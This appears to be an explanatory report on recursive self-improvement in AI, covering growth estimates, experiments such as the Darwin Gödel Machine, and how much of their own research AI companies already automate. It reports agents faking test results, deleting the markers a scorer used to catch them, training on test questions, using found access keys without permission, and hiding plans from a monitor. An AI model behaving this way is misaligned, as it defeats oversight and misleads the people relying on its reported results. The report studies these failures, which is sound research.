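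The estimated total depends almost entirely on the gains multiplying. Turchin's evidence comes from computer chess, where adding processors and making them faster each bring diminishing returns, but doing both multiplied the separate gains. This evidence covers only two of the thirty levels. If only ten levels were independent and each doubled performance, the total gain would be about 1,000-fold. If all thirty were independent but each added only 50%, it would be about 190,000-fold.

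The AI in Turchin's example improves itself but does not get better at doing so. The example therefore shows, at most, that the improvement need not be recursive.

### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress, at the rate of the last hundred years, within a decade, even if AI software never entered an accelerating feedback loop.

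They start by comparing the growth of human and AI research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year worldwide. They estimate that AI research effort, measured by the number of human researchers who could contribute as much, grows about 25-fold a year. This combines a tenfold gain because models need less computation to run with a 2.5-fold gain from more chips. AI now contributes much less research than people do, but they expect it to catch up within two decades and perhaps much sooner. From then on, total research effort would grow at roughly AI's rate.

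After allowing for ideas getting harder to find and for researchers duplicating each other's work, they calculate that a century of progress in ten years would require research effort to grow about 600-fold. They compare this with two cases for the decade after AI catches up:

| Growth per year | Conservative case | Aggressive case |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for training | none | 2 times |
| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5 times | 5 times |
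| Compute for running AI | 2 times | 2.5 times |
| AI research effort | 5 times | 25 times |
| AI research effort over ten years | about 10 million times | about 100 trillion times |

Only the aggressive case includes the software feedback loop, which MacAskill and Moorhouse think has a roughly even chance of accelerating progress. In the conservative case, electricity shortages have already stopped training runs from getting larger, but research effort still grows ten million-fold, enough, by their calculation, for more than three hundred years of progress.

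The figure of 600 depends heavily on how much work researchers duplicate. In Charles Jones's growth model, if human effort would otherwise have grown by 4% a year, the required increase is about 850-fold with no duplication (λ = 1) and about 25,000-fold with duplication at λ = 0.5. A ten-million-fold increase is far above both. But if AI research effort grew only 2.2-fold a year, the total increase would be about 3,000-fold, which is enough with no duplication but much too little at λ = 0.5.

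A more familiar objection is that research needs laboratories, equipment and time-consuming experiments, and more thinking cannot replace all of these. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this would slow progress, and allow for it by requiring ten times as much research effort. They reply that AI could design much better experiments, reuse old data, and replace some physical tests with simulations. They add that the overall pace is an average across fields, so the slowest field does not set it. This is true, but it weakens their conclusion, because a decade with several centuries' worth of progress in mathematics and hardly any new medicines could meet their standard, and most people would not recognise it as a century of technological progress.

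The conservative case also includes some self-improvement. Of the ten million-fold increase, about 10,000-fold comes from better algorithms, and AI would by then be doing much of the research that produces them. That is RSI in Ord's broad sense, though it doesn't accelerate. Without any better algorithms, research effort would grow only about 1,000-fold, which is barely enough by MacAskill and Moorhouse's first figure and too little once they allow for experiments. People would still find some improvements themselves, so the true figure without RSI lies between 1,000-fold and ten million-fold. The argument gives good reason to think that very rapid technological change does not need an accelerating loop, but it does not show that such change could happen with AI contributing nothing to its own improvement.

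MacAskill and Moorhouse use "intelligence explosion" for both cases, even though AI research effort grows at a constant rate in the conservative one. They treat rapid industrial growth separately. Robots that build factories, which then build more robots, would form a feedback loop that could continue without the robots becoming more intelligent.

### Dangers that do not depend on the loop

RSI therefore looks necessary for an explosion in Good's sense, and probably for the fastest rise that today's methods could produce, but not for superintelligence. Limiting RSI would slow AI progress and give people more time to test each generation of AI before the next, but it would not remove the other dangers of powerful AI.

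Some dangers come from the speed of technological change. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 taking place in ten years. In that decade, the United States drops an atomic bomb on Hiroshima three months after starting the Manhattan Project, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier. Technology would speed up, but people would still think, argue and hold elections at their usual pace. MacAskill and Moorhouse list dangers including new biological weapons, swarms of armed drones, and a small group using AI to seize power, none of which requires an AI that improves itself.

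Misalignment doesn't require self-improvement either. A company could train a very capable model with the wrong aims using only human researchers and many chips. Turchin thought that learning alone might make an AI dangerous, and concluded that safety could not depend on preventing self-improvement. If Byrnes is right, a few people with a new algorithm and a handful of chips could create the same danger.

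Even if the best models stopped improving, their present abilities would keep getting cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the cost of compute for a fixed piece of AI work falls at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and less than $1,000 in ten. One job they consider is an AI search that found nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux operating system, each of which could give a user more control over the computer than they should have. The search also drafted repairs, but an attacker could skip that step. Much of the expected fall in cost comes from better software, so a limit that slowed software research would delay it. If only cheaper hardware reduced the cost, by 1.5-fold a year, the $1 billion job would still cost about $17 million after ten years, which many governments and some criminal groups could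 afford.

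## What small experiments in self-improvement have shown

Estimates of the feedback loop's strength mostly come from human research and company surveys. Experiments can test the loop more directly, and researchers have built small systems in which AI changes its own software and then tests the result. The idea behind these systems began as theory, before language models existed.

### From proof to testing

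In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a program that could rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite was an improvement. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who studied statements that refer to themselves.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a second program that searches for proofs. It also has axioms describing its hardware, its own starting code, whatever is known about its surroundings, and what counts as success, such as the total reward it can expect over its remaining life. The searcher generates possible rewrites and tries to prove one statement about each:

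expected success if the machine switches to the new code now > expected success if it keeps its present code

Once the machine has a proof, it makes the change, which may replace all of its code, including the proof searcher. The value of keeping the present code already includes any better rewrites that code might find later, so the proof shows that switching now is better than waiting. The same rule protects the machine's goals, because it can adopt a new definition of success only if the old definition rates the change as an improvement.

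Requiring a proof before each change is about as cautious as self-improvement could be, although the guarantee is only as good as the axioms. It is also very hard to achieve. Gödel showed that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine has to ignore some real improvements. Time is a bigger problem. Schmidhuber's search method tries out programs that generate proofs, and gives longer programs a smaller share of the time. If programs are built from ten basic instructions, one that is 20 instructions long gets one part in 10²⁰ of the time, so finding a proof this way could take around 10²⁰ times as long as running the right program directly. The machine may speed up its own search, but it has to find the first such proof with the original slow method.

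Nobody can even write down suitable axioms for language models. Suppose an agent considers giving itself a tool for running tests. Whether the tool helps depends on how a network with billions of weights responds to it and on what work people later give the agent. A tool designed for one kind of project may hinder the agent on another. The agent can't prove in advance that the tool will help, but an afternoon of trials would give a fair idea.

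Researchers had begun to replace proof with testing before language models were useful for self-improvement. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) noted that nobody had yet built a Gödel machine, and proposed judging each change by its observed effect on performance. It also warned that a system in deceptive surroundings may not observe enough to make useful changes. Language models made testing much more productive because they can suggest sensible changes to code. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) identifies Gödel Agent (2024) as the first self-rewriting framework built on a language model.

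### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known of these systems combines testing with an idea from evolution, which is to keep many old versions and build on any of them. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, started with a simple coding agent. It ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Each round then had five steps:

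1. The program picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few working children.
2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement.
3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own scaffold, which produces a new agent, the child.
4. The child attempts 10 programming tasks and, if it can still edit code, 50 more. The strongest agents attempt up to 200.
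5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The chance of being picked as a parent is proportional to

1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n)

where α is the share of tasks the agent solves and n is its number of working children. An agent that solves half the tasks and has no children gets a weight of 0.5, about ten times the weight of a childless agent that solves 20%. After four working children, its weight falls to 0.1, only about twice as much as the weaker agent's. The program therefore keeps returning to agents that do not look like the best. This was useful, since the line of ancestors leading to the best agent on one benchmark twice dipped in score before rising again.

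That benchmark was SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can fix reported problems in real Python projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents improved through ordinary engineering, such as learning to view selected lines of a file, replace a single passage, and have a model choose the best of several attempts at a task.

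Only the scaffold changed, not the underlying models, and the agents could not edit the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Zhang, Hu and colleagues suggest that later versions might rewrite their own training code, but they left this out because training a large model takes so much compute.

They also ran versions of the system with parts removed. The Polyglot scores here come from a sample of 50 tasks:

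| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

The SWE-bench score rose by 19 points when the starting agent made every change. Letting improved agents make the changes added another 11, so most of the gain did not depend on the improver getting better. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and $22,000, while a run without self-improvement cost about $10,000 for the same number of rounds. Nobody knows what the cheaper version would have achieved with another $12,000.

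The Polyglot results are another reason for caution. The best agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks that the program used to select it, but 30.7% on the whole benchmark. Whenever a program picks the highest of many noisy scores, some of the apparent gain is luck. The rest seems real, since three full runs on the 50 tasks gave similar results.

Some of the gains carried over to other models. The scaffold the system developed on SWE-bench raised the score of a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 19% to 59.5%. The Polyglot scaffold, which the system developed with an OpenAI model, raised the scores of two Claude models by little more than one point each.

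The clearest case of cheating came in a separate run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes wrote out a command and its result as plain text without running anything. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed when none had run. Zhang, Hu and colleagues gave the system the task of fixing this. Their software added markers to the record whenever an agent used a tool. An agent lost points if those markers appeared in the model's own text, because that meant the model was imitating a tool instead of using one.

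One agent scored 1.67 out of 2 with a partial but genuine solution. Another, only two changes removed from the original agent, got a perfect score by deleting from the record the markers that the scoring software used to detect the problem, despite instructions to leave them alone. The researchers had hidden the scoring code from the agents, which gamed the score more often when they could see it.

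The invented test results were a fault in the underlying model. Removing the markers was worse in one respect, because it was a lasting change to the agent's code and the system gave it the highest score in the archive. People noticed only because they read the agent's changes.

### Changing the training code and the weights

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, published a much simpler loop called autoresearch. It gives a coding agent a script of about 630 lines that trains a small language model on one chip. The agent edits the script, trains a model for five minutes, and measures how well the model predicts text. It keeps the edit if the result improves and undoes it otherwise. Under the task instructions in *Toward Generalist Autonomous Research via Hypothesis-Tree Refinement* (2026), the agent may not change the data, the time limit or the code that measures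 the result.

VentureBeat reported that the agent ran 126 experiments in one night and reduced the prediction error from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In a run of about two days, it tried roughly 700 changes and kept about 20. Karpathy then tried the kept changes on a model with twice as many layers, and wrote in a post quoted by Creators' AI that every one of them helped there too. A change that only looked good by luck would probably have failed this second test. Together, the changes cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

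*The Karpathy Loop*, a Fortune article (Kahn, 2026), presented the experiment as a glimpse of where AI is heading. But the 700 experiments did not improve the model running the agent, so this was not yet recursive self-improvement. A large AI company could use the agent's discoveries to improve that model, provided they also worked on much larger models.

SIA, another system from 2026, does change a model's weights. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, an overview of that year's research, an agent reads the full record of an attempt at a task, then either rewrites the scaffold or trains the model further. On a task of classifying Chinese legal texts, changing only the scaffold stopped improving the score at 50%, and training the weights as well raised it to 70%. This suggests that a scaffold has limits that training can overcome. However, SIA's developers measured the gain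 on the same tasks that the system had practised on.

The same overview covers two tests that gave agents more freedom. In PostTrainBench, agents had to carry out the later stages of a language model's training by themselves. They beat human experts on one task with a very clear measure of success, but did much worse than people overall. Some trained the model on the test questions, and others downloaded a model that somebody had already finished training. One agent found access keys in its environment and used them without permission to generate data.

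In the Meta-Agent Challenge, AI systems had a day to build a working agent, and only 5 of 39 configurations beat a simple version built by a human engineer. One system built a program that failed on purpose so that its error messages revealed the correct answers. According to the overview, stronger models did this kind of thing more often and more subtly.

Zitong Yang, whose Stanford doctoral thesis was on self-improving AI, considers checking the results the main obstacle. He argued in an interview with Der Spiegel that a loop might stop after one round if the AI could not tell whether its work was any good (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). These experiments suggest a less obvious outcome, in which the loop continues and the scores keep rising while the system gets no better at the real task.

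### Whether the improver got better at improving

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides some evidence that later agents were better at changing their own code. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the starting agent made every change. But the system's tasks were coding tasks, and changing an agent is also coding, so an agent that got better at one would naturally get better at the other. Higher scores on a task like writing poetry would not have made the agent better at rewriting its own software.

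In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two abilities. Each of their agents is a single program in which one part does the task and another, the meta agent, can rewrite the program, including itself. The system first spent 100 rounds predicting which papers AI conferences had accepted and designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot.

The researchers then took the meta agents that had developed, stopped them from changing any further, and gave them a new job. They had 50 attempts to build an agent that could grade solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems. The measure was

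imp@50 = test score of the best new agent − test score of the starting agent

| Source of the meta agent | Median imp@50 |
|---|---|
| The original, before any self-improvement | 0.00 |
| A Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to the earlier tasks | 0.00 |
| The new system, after working on the earlier tasks | 0.63 |

When the researchers transferred only the meta agent, without the part that did the earlier tasks, the gain was still 0.62. This is good evidence that the meta agent had learned something general about improving. The meta agents had added software to track scores and a lasting memory of what had worked. In one note, a meta agent wrote that the most accurate paper reviewer was rejecting too many papers, and proposed combining it with a more balanced one.

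The starting agent scored zero because its answers were in the wrong format, so some of the gain to 0.63 came simply from fixing that. In a longer comparison, which is more relevant to an intelligence explosion, the researchers let both the original and the improved versions keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds on the mathematics task. The improved version reached 0.64 and the original reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. The better improver gave the system a head start but not a clearly higher final score.

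Higher scores are harder to improve on, which may have hidden a small advantage. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. The underlying models stayed fixed, so the system could learn to use their existing abilities better but could not give them new ones.

Another approach chooses which agents to build on by how well their descendants perform. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which combines the results of all an agent's descendants into a single measure. This recovers part of Schmidhuber's original idea, in which the proof also had to account for later changes. Under certain assumptions, knowing the measure exactly would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine, but a real system can only estimate it from the few descendants it has had time to test.

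### AI agents as alignment researchers

AI that can do research might also make AI safer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They chose ten known problems, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each, they asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to find a training method that reduced the problem in an open model with about 2 to 7 billion weights.

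Five agents worked on each problem in parallel for up to 48 hours, sharing their results. For every attempt, an agent wrote a short paper describing its method, and a monitoring model checked the code. The agent then trained the small model for about half an hour on one chip, and a separate program tested it. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and methods that significantly reduced the model's general abilities did not count.

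For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the possible improvement a method had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − old score) / (perfect score − old score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five benchmarks. This measure penalises methods that neglect any one benchmark more than an ordinary average does. If a method closed half the gap on two benchmarks but only 2% on a third, the ordinary average would be 34% and the geometric mean 17%.

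For all ten problems, the leading method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never worked on. The methods selected for further testing still helped on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. When agents worked on only one benchmark, the results did not generalise in this way, so using several different benchmarks was important to the success.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 researchers who had worked on AI safety for two and a half years on average. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented. The researchers worked on seven of the ten problems. The agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Running an agent cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers received $150 an hour.

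This comparison heavily favoured the agents. People submitted an idea without seeing how it performed, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 scored attempts. For three of the seven problems, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. They also started 30 runs from a human idea, and these did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction.

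Most of the agents' methods came from existing research. On sycophancy, 98% of the attempts used versions of one published approach. The agents were good at trying many variations and keeping the best, which is easier when every attempt gets a score within hours. Kirgis and colleagues' study also used Opus 4.8, but there the agents had to judge the quality of their own research and did badly.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Others made training data that imitated the tests, or tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. None of the methods reported as the best came from these attempts. The monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have shared some of their blind spots.

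In another test, closer to recursive self-improvement, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve the alignment of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It could do this only by creating training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best used around 2,400 examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten problems. The released Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%.

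A less capable model had therefore done useful alignment work on a more capable one, which is what each generation would have to do in a safe chain of self-improvement. But the early version had already received some alignment training, and Sonnet 5 was working towards the same audit that measured its success. In its own training, Anthropic had to deal with many problems outside the ten. The experiment also stopped after one step, so it did not test whether the improved model could align a successor.

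All of this depends on knowing which problem to look for and being able to measure it. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* about research where that is not possible. Even agents that were not trying to sabotage anything might make systematic errors that neither they nor people noticed, and developers would then trust a model that was not aligned. Chen and colleagues are also concerned that alignment might improve more slowly than ability, which is often easier to measure. Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days, so each test of a fix would take days too.

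### From small experiments to large systems

A single small experiment can prove that something is possible. For example, one agent that removes the markers from its own record shows that such systems can cheat. Finding no cheating is much weaker evidence that they don't. If researchers examine 80 agents and all are honest, the true rate of cheating could still be nearly 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. If a company's agents made 100,000 changes at that rate, more than 3,000 would be dishonest. The company's rate might also be higher, since its models would be stronger.

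Small experiments are good for finding out why a self-improvement loop stalls, because researchers can rerun the loop with one part changed. The Darwin Gödel Machine made little progress without its archive, because one bad change made all later changes harder. It is harder to tell whether a loop is speeding up, because benchmark scores cannot exceed 100% and must level off even if the system's underlying ability does not. A system built on a fixed model may also stop improving because it has reached that model's limits, which would not predict what happens when each round trains a better model.

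The number of rounds can also overstate how many generations an experiment covers. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for eighty rounds, but a new agent can descend from any earlier one, including the first. The agent that cheated its way to a perfect score was only two changes away from the original. If a serious flaw entered a line of agents about once in every hundred generations, about 5% of lines would have it after five generations and 63% after a hundred. Short experiments would usually miss this build-up of errors over repeated rounds, which Liu and colleagues name as one of the main obstacles to reliable self-improvement.

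The evidence is mixed on whether results carry over to larger models. According to *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the developers of LIFE-HARNESS improved a scaffold using a model with 4 billion weights, and the changes also helped 17 other models. Chen and colleagues' agents worked directly on models with 32 and 72 billion weights for a week and reduced all ten alignment problems together. But with another system, HarnessX, the weakest models gained the most, probably because strong models could already work around a poor scaffold. An earlier research project run by Anthropic's agents did well on its benchmark but did not help in production.

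Repeating the same experiment with a series of larger and more capable models would be more informative than any one result. Gains that shrank at every step would be a reason to doubt that the loop could sustain itself, and gains that grew would be a warning. But each step would also make the experiment larger. Zhang, Hu and colleagues are confident that their work was never unsafe, "but scaled up versions of it could be". One of them, Jeff Clune, has since co-founded a company, Recursive Superintelligence, to build such systems. In July 2026 he told Schlak that there was about a 10% chance of self-improving AI within two years and a 50% chance within five.

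## How much of AI research AI already does inside companies

Most of the small experiments left the underlying model unchanged, but the largest AI companies use their current models every day to help build the next ones. This is already recursive self-improvement (RSI) by Ord's broad definition, provided that the new models can help more than the current ones. A rule confining RSI to small experiments would therefore have to freeze or roll back work that companies already do. The extent of the rollback would depend on how much of the research AI does, and the companies' figures on this are easy to misread.

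### Google's AlphaEvolve

An early case at full scale was AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025 (Novikov, Vũ et al., *AlphaEvolve*, 2025). An engineer supplies a program and an automatic way of scoring it. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the code, the software tests each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. AlphaEvolve resembles the Darwin Gödel Machine, except that it improves whatever program the engineer supplies rather than its own scaffold.

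Google used the results in three parts of its business:

- **Data centres.** AlphaEvolve found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines. A machine that runs out of memory may still have idle processors, and the new rule recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources that would otherwise go to waste.
- **Chips.** It simplified an arithmetic circuit for a coming generation of Google's AI chips. The chip's designers checked that the circuit still worked correctly.
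- **Model training.** It found a better way to divide up the large matrix multiplications used in training Gemini. That operation became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

In the last case, Gemini had helped to speed up its own training, but the gain was small. If every generation cut training time by another 1%, ten generations would shorten it by less than 10%. Novikov and colleagues called the gains moderate and noted that each cycle of improvement took months. AlphaEvolve also needs a score that a computer can calculate, so people had to choose problems whose solutions could be scored that way.

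### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's best-known figure is that Claude wrote over 80% of its code in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic counted lines merged into its production codebase that it could attribute to Claude. Other software generated some of the remaining lines, so people wrote less than 20%. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, October 2026) reports on a securities filing that gave the share of "code contributions", which may not be exactly the same measure.

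The amount of code has risen even faster than Claude's share of it. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic said this figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. In the third quarter, according to the filing, daily code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If code measured research, Anthropic's research would have been more than five times as fast in the summer as in the spring, and no other evidence suggests a speedup close to that.

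A different measure, published in September, is meant to cover all of Anthropic's AI research and development. In August, Claude led about 26% of this work, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervised. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, internal messages and other documents, and sorted them into 378 detailed categories. Claude then investigated how staff did each kind of work, and a separate copy rated that work on a scale developed by Epoch AI.

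This is more informative than the share of code written by AI, because it includes work such as designing experiments. But Claude was rating its own role, and its ratings could be consistently too high or too low. The tasks also differ in importance, so leading a quarter of them would mean much less if the other three quarters included all the decisions that determine how good the next model is.

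At Anthropic, AI does much of the work and most of the checking. The company's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also reports that its agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and that an automatic system blocked about one in 47,000 before it took effect. Each week, other software flagged about 100,000 records of agents' work for a closer look and passed around 50 of the most serious to people, IT之家 reported.

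### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached a goal it set a year earlier, to create an "automated research intern". *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Pogorelec, 2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. OpenAI's next goal is to create, by March 2028, an automated AI researcher that would set its own research questions and need less supervision.

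By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every human workday. In June the ratio had still been below one, so it more than tripled in about two months. Some news coverage overstated the figure. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) described it as three days of research output, but OpenAI had reported effort, which includes time agents spend on bad ideas.

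Use of agents also varied widely among researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day on agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while researchers at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per researcher reached its highest level since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025. This number is a closer measure of research progress than agent hours, but Pogorelec notes that the increase coincided with more compute becoming available. In Naam's comparison, OpenAI's experiments had grown far less than its token use.

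### From more work to more progress

Activity figures have some value. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out how much faster research must have become for Anthropic's engineers to merge eight times as much code. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and half on everything else, and every project needs fixed amounts of both. Even if coding took no time, she could finish only twice as many projects and would write only twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that either code was replacing some of the other work or the projects were using much more code than before.

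Assuming that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, Kwa (2026) found that every standard economic model he tried implied that coding agents had at least doubled a researcher's total output. Others at METR disagreed with his assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the one about code quality. The amount of code can grow without a matching increase in progress. For example, one reader commenting on Kwa's post described being able to test more product ideas at lower cost, but finding good ones about as often as before.

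Asking researchers directly also has problems. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams, and the median respondent said its Mythos Preview model let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. But a person may do a task four times as fast without producing four times as much value, particularly if nobody would have bothered with the task before. METR (2026) therefore asked about speed and value separately in its survey.

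In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used another staff survey to argue that its models were not close to automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that argument in May and found that the survey provided little evidence either way. The sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but based on other evidence. It also objected that the report had overlooked that AI might greatly accelerate research before fully automating it.

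### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Anthropic then invited METR in to look for such an acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most thorough outside examination so far of how AI affects research at a leading company. Staff equal to about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, including scores for unreleased Anthropic models.

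The assessment concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The public evidence for this comes mostly from Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the combined benchmark score that Cunningham and colleagues used. METR compared how fast the score had risen before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the results:

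| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure across all developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the recent rise look steeper than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise kept the same pace. The unreleased internal models make that much harder to argue.

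The faster pace could have causes other than AI. METR was confident that the most obvious alternative, faster growth in training compute, was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought that other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, for example, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace without AI's help.

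The reasons behind the 80% are mostly secret. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said this information could help other developers move faster, which is plausible, and METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose that the redactions existed. Still, outsiders have to take the attribution to AI largely on trust, though they can check more of the evidence for the acceleration itself.

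METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member discussed a job with Anthropic during the period and turned down an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. Partway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and making models more capable.

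Anthropic's public statements had been more cautious than METR's, so nothing here suggests that METR exaggerated to please its host. The public version of Anthropic's August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version called it plausible that the true figure was above 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but METR thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

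### What a doubled pace would imply

If AI has doubled the overall pace, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Progress comes from both better software and more training compute. If each had contributed half of the earlier progress and compute kept growing as before, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three times.
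2. Finding software improvements takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and can partly replace each other, labour has to rise by the square of the gain, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour. This brings her to a rough guess of ten times.

Cotra compares the result with informal reports from Anthropic's staff of about a twelvefold gain. She means something like researchers doing everything, including thinking and reading, ten times as fast, not that each researcher now has the help of nine colleagues.

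The second step assumes that the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is 1. If it were 0.5, with equal weights, unlimited labour could at most double research effort, so AI labour alone could not have made software progress three times as fast. METR's finding is therefore relevant to the debate about bottlenecks. If the pace has doubled and AI labour is the main reason, a shortage of compute is probably not yet holding research back severely. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also found no bottleneck that would obviously prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted much of that analysis.

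The twelvefold figure happens to match the gain that Cunningham and colleagues thought engineers would have needed for the loop to sustain its own acceleration, but this does not show that Anthropic has reached that threshold. The researchers calculated the threshold for about 16 points of improvement on the capabilities index, and models have improved further since, which raises the gain required. The staff reports are also informal, and people often overestimate how much AI helps them.

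Anthropic's safety policy has its own threshold for progress that AI has "dramatically accelerated". The threshold is met when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic told investors in the autumn that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra interprets the METR assessment to mean that Anthropic has already met it.

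### Longer tasks

A second METR report in November used public models and a different measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes successfully half the time. METR introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), after timing experts on the same kinds of task, most of which involve software.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. At an earlier rate of doubling every seven months, it would have grown a little over threefold a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach as much as 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people who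 tried them.

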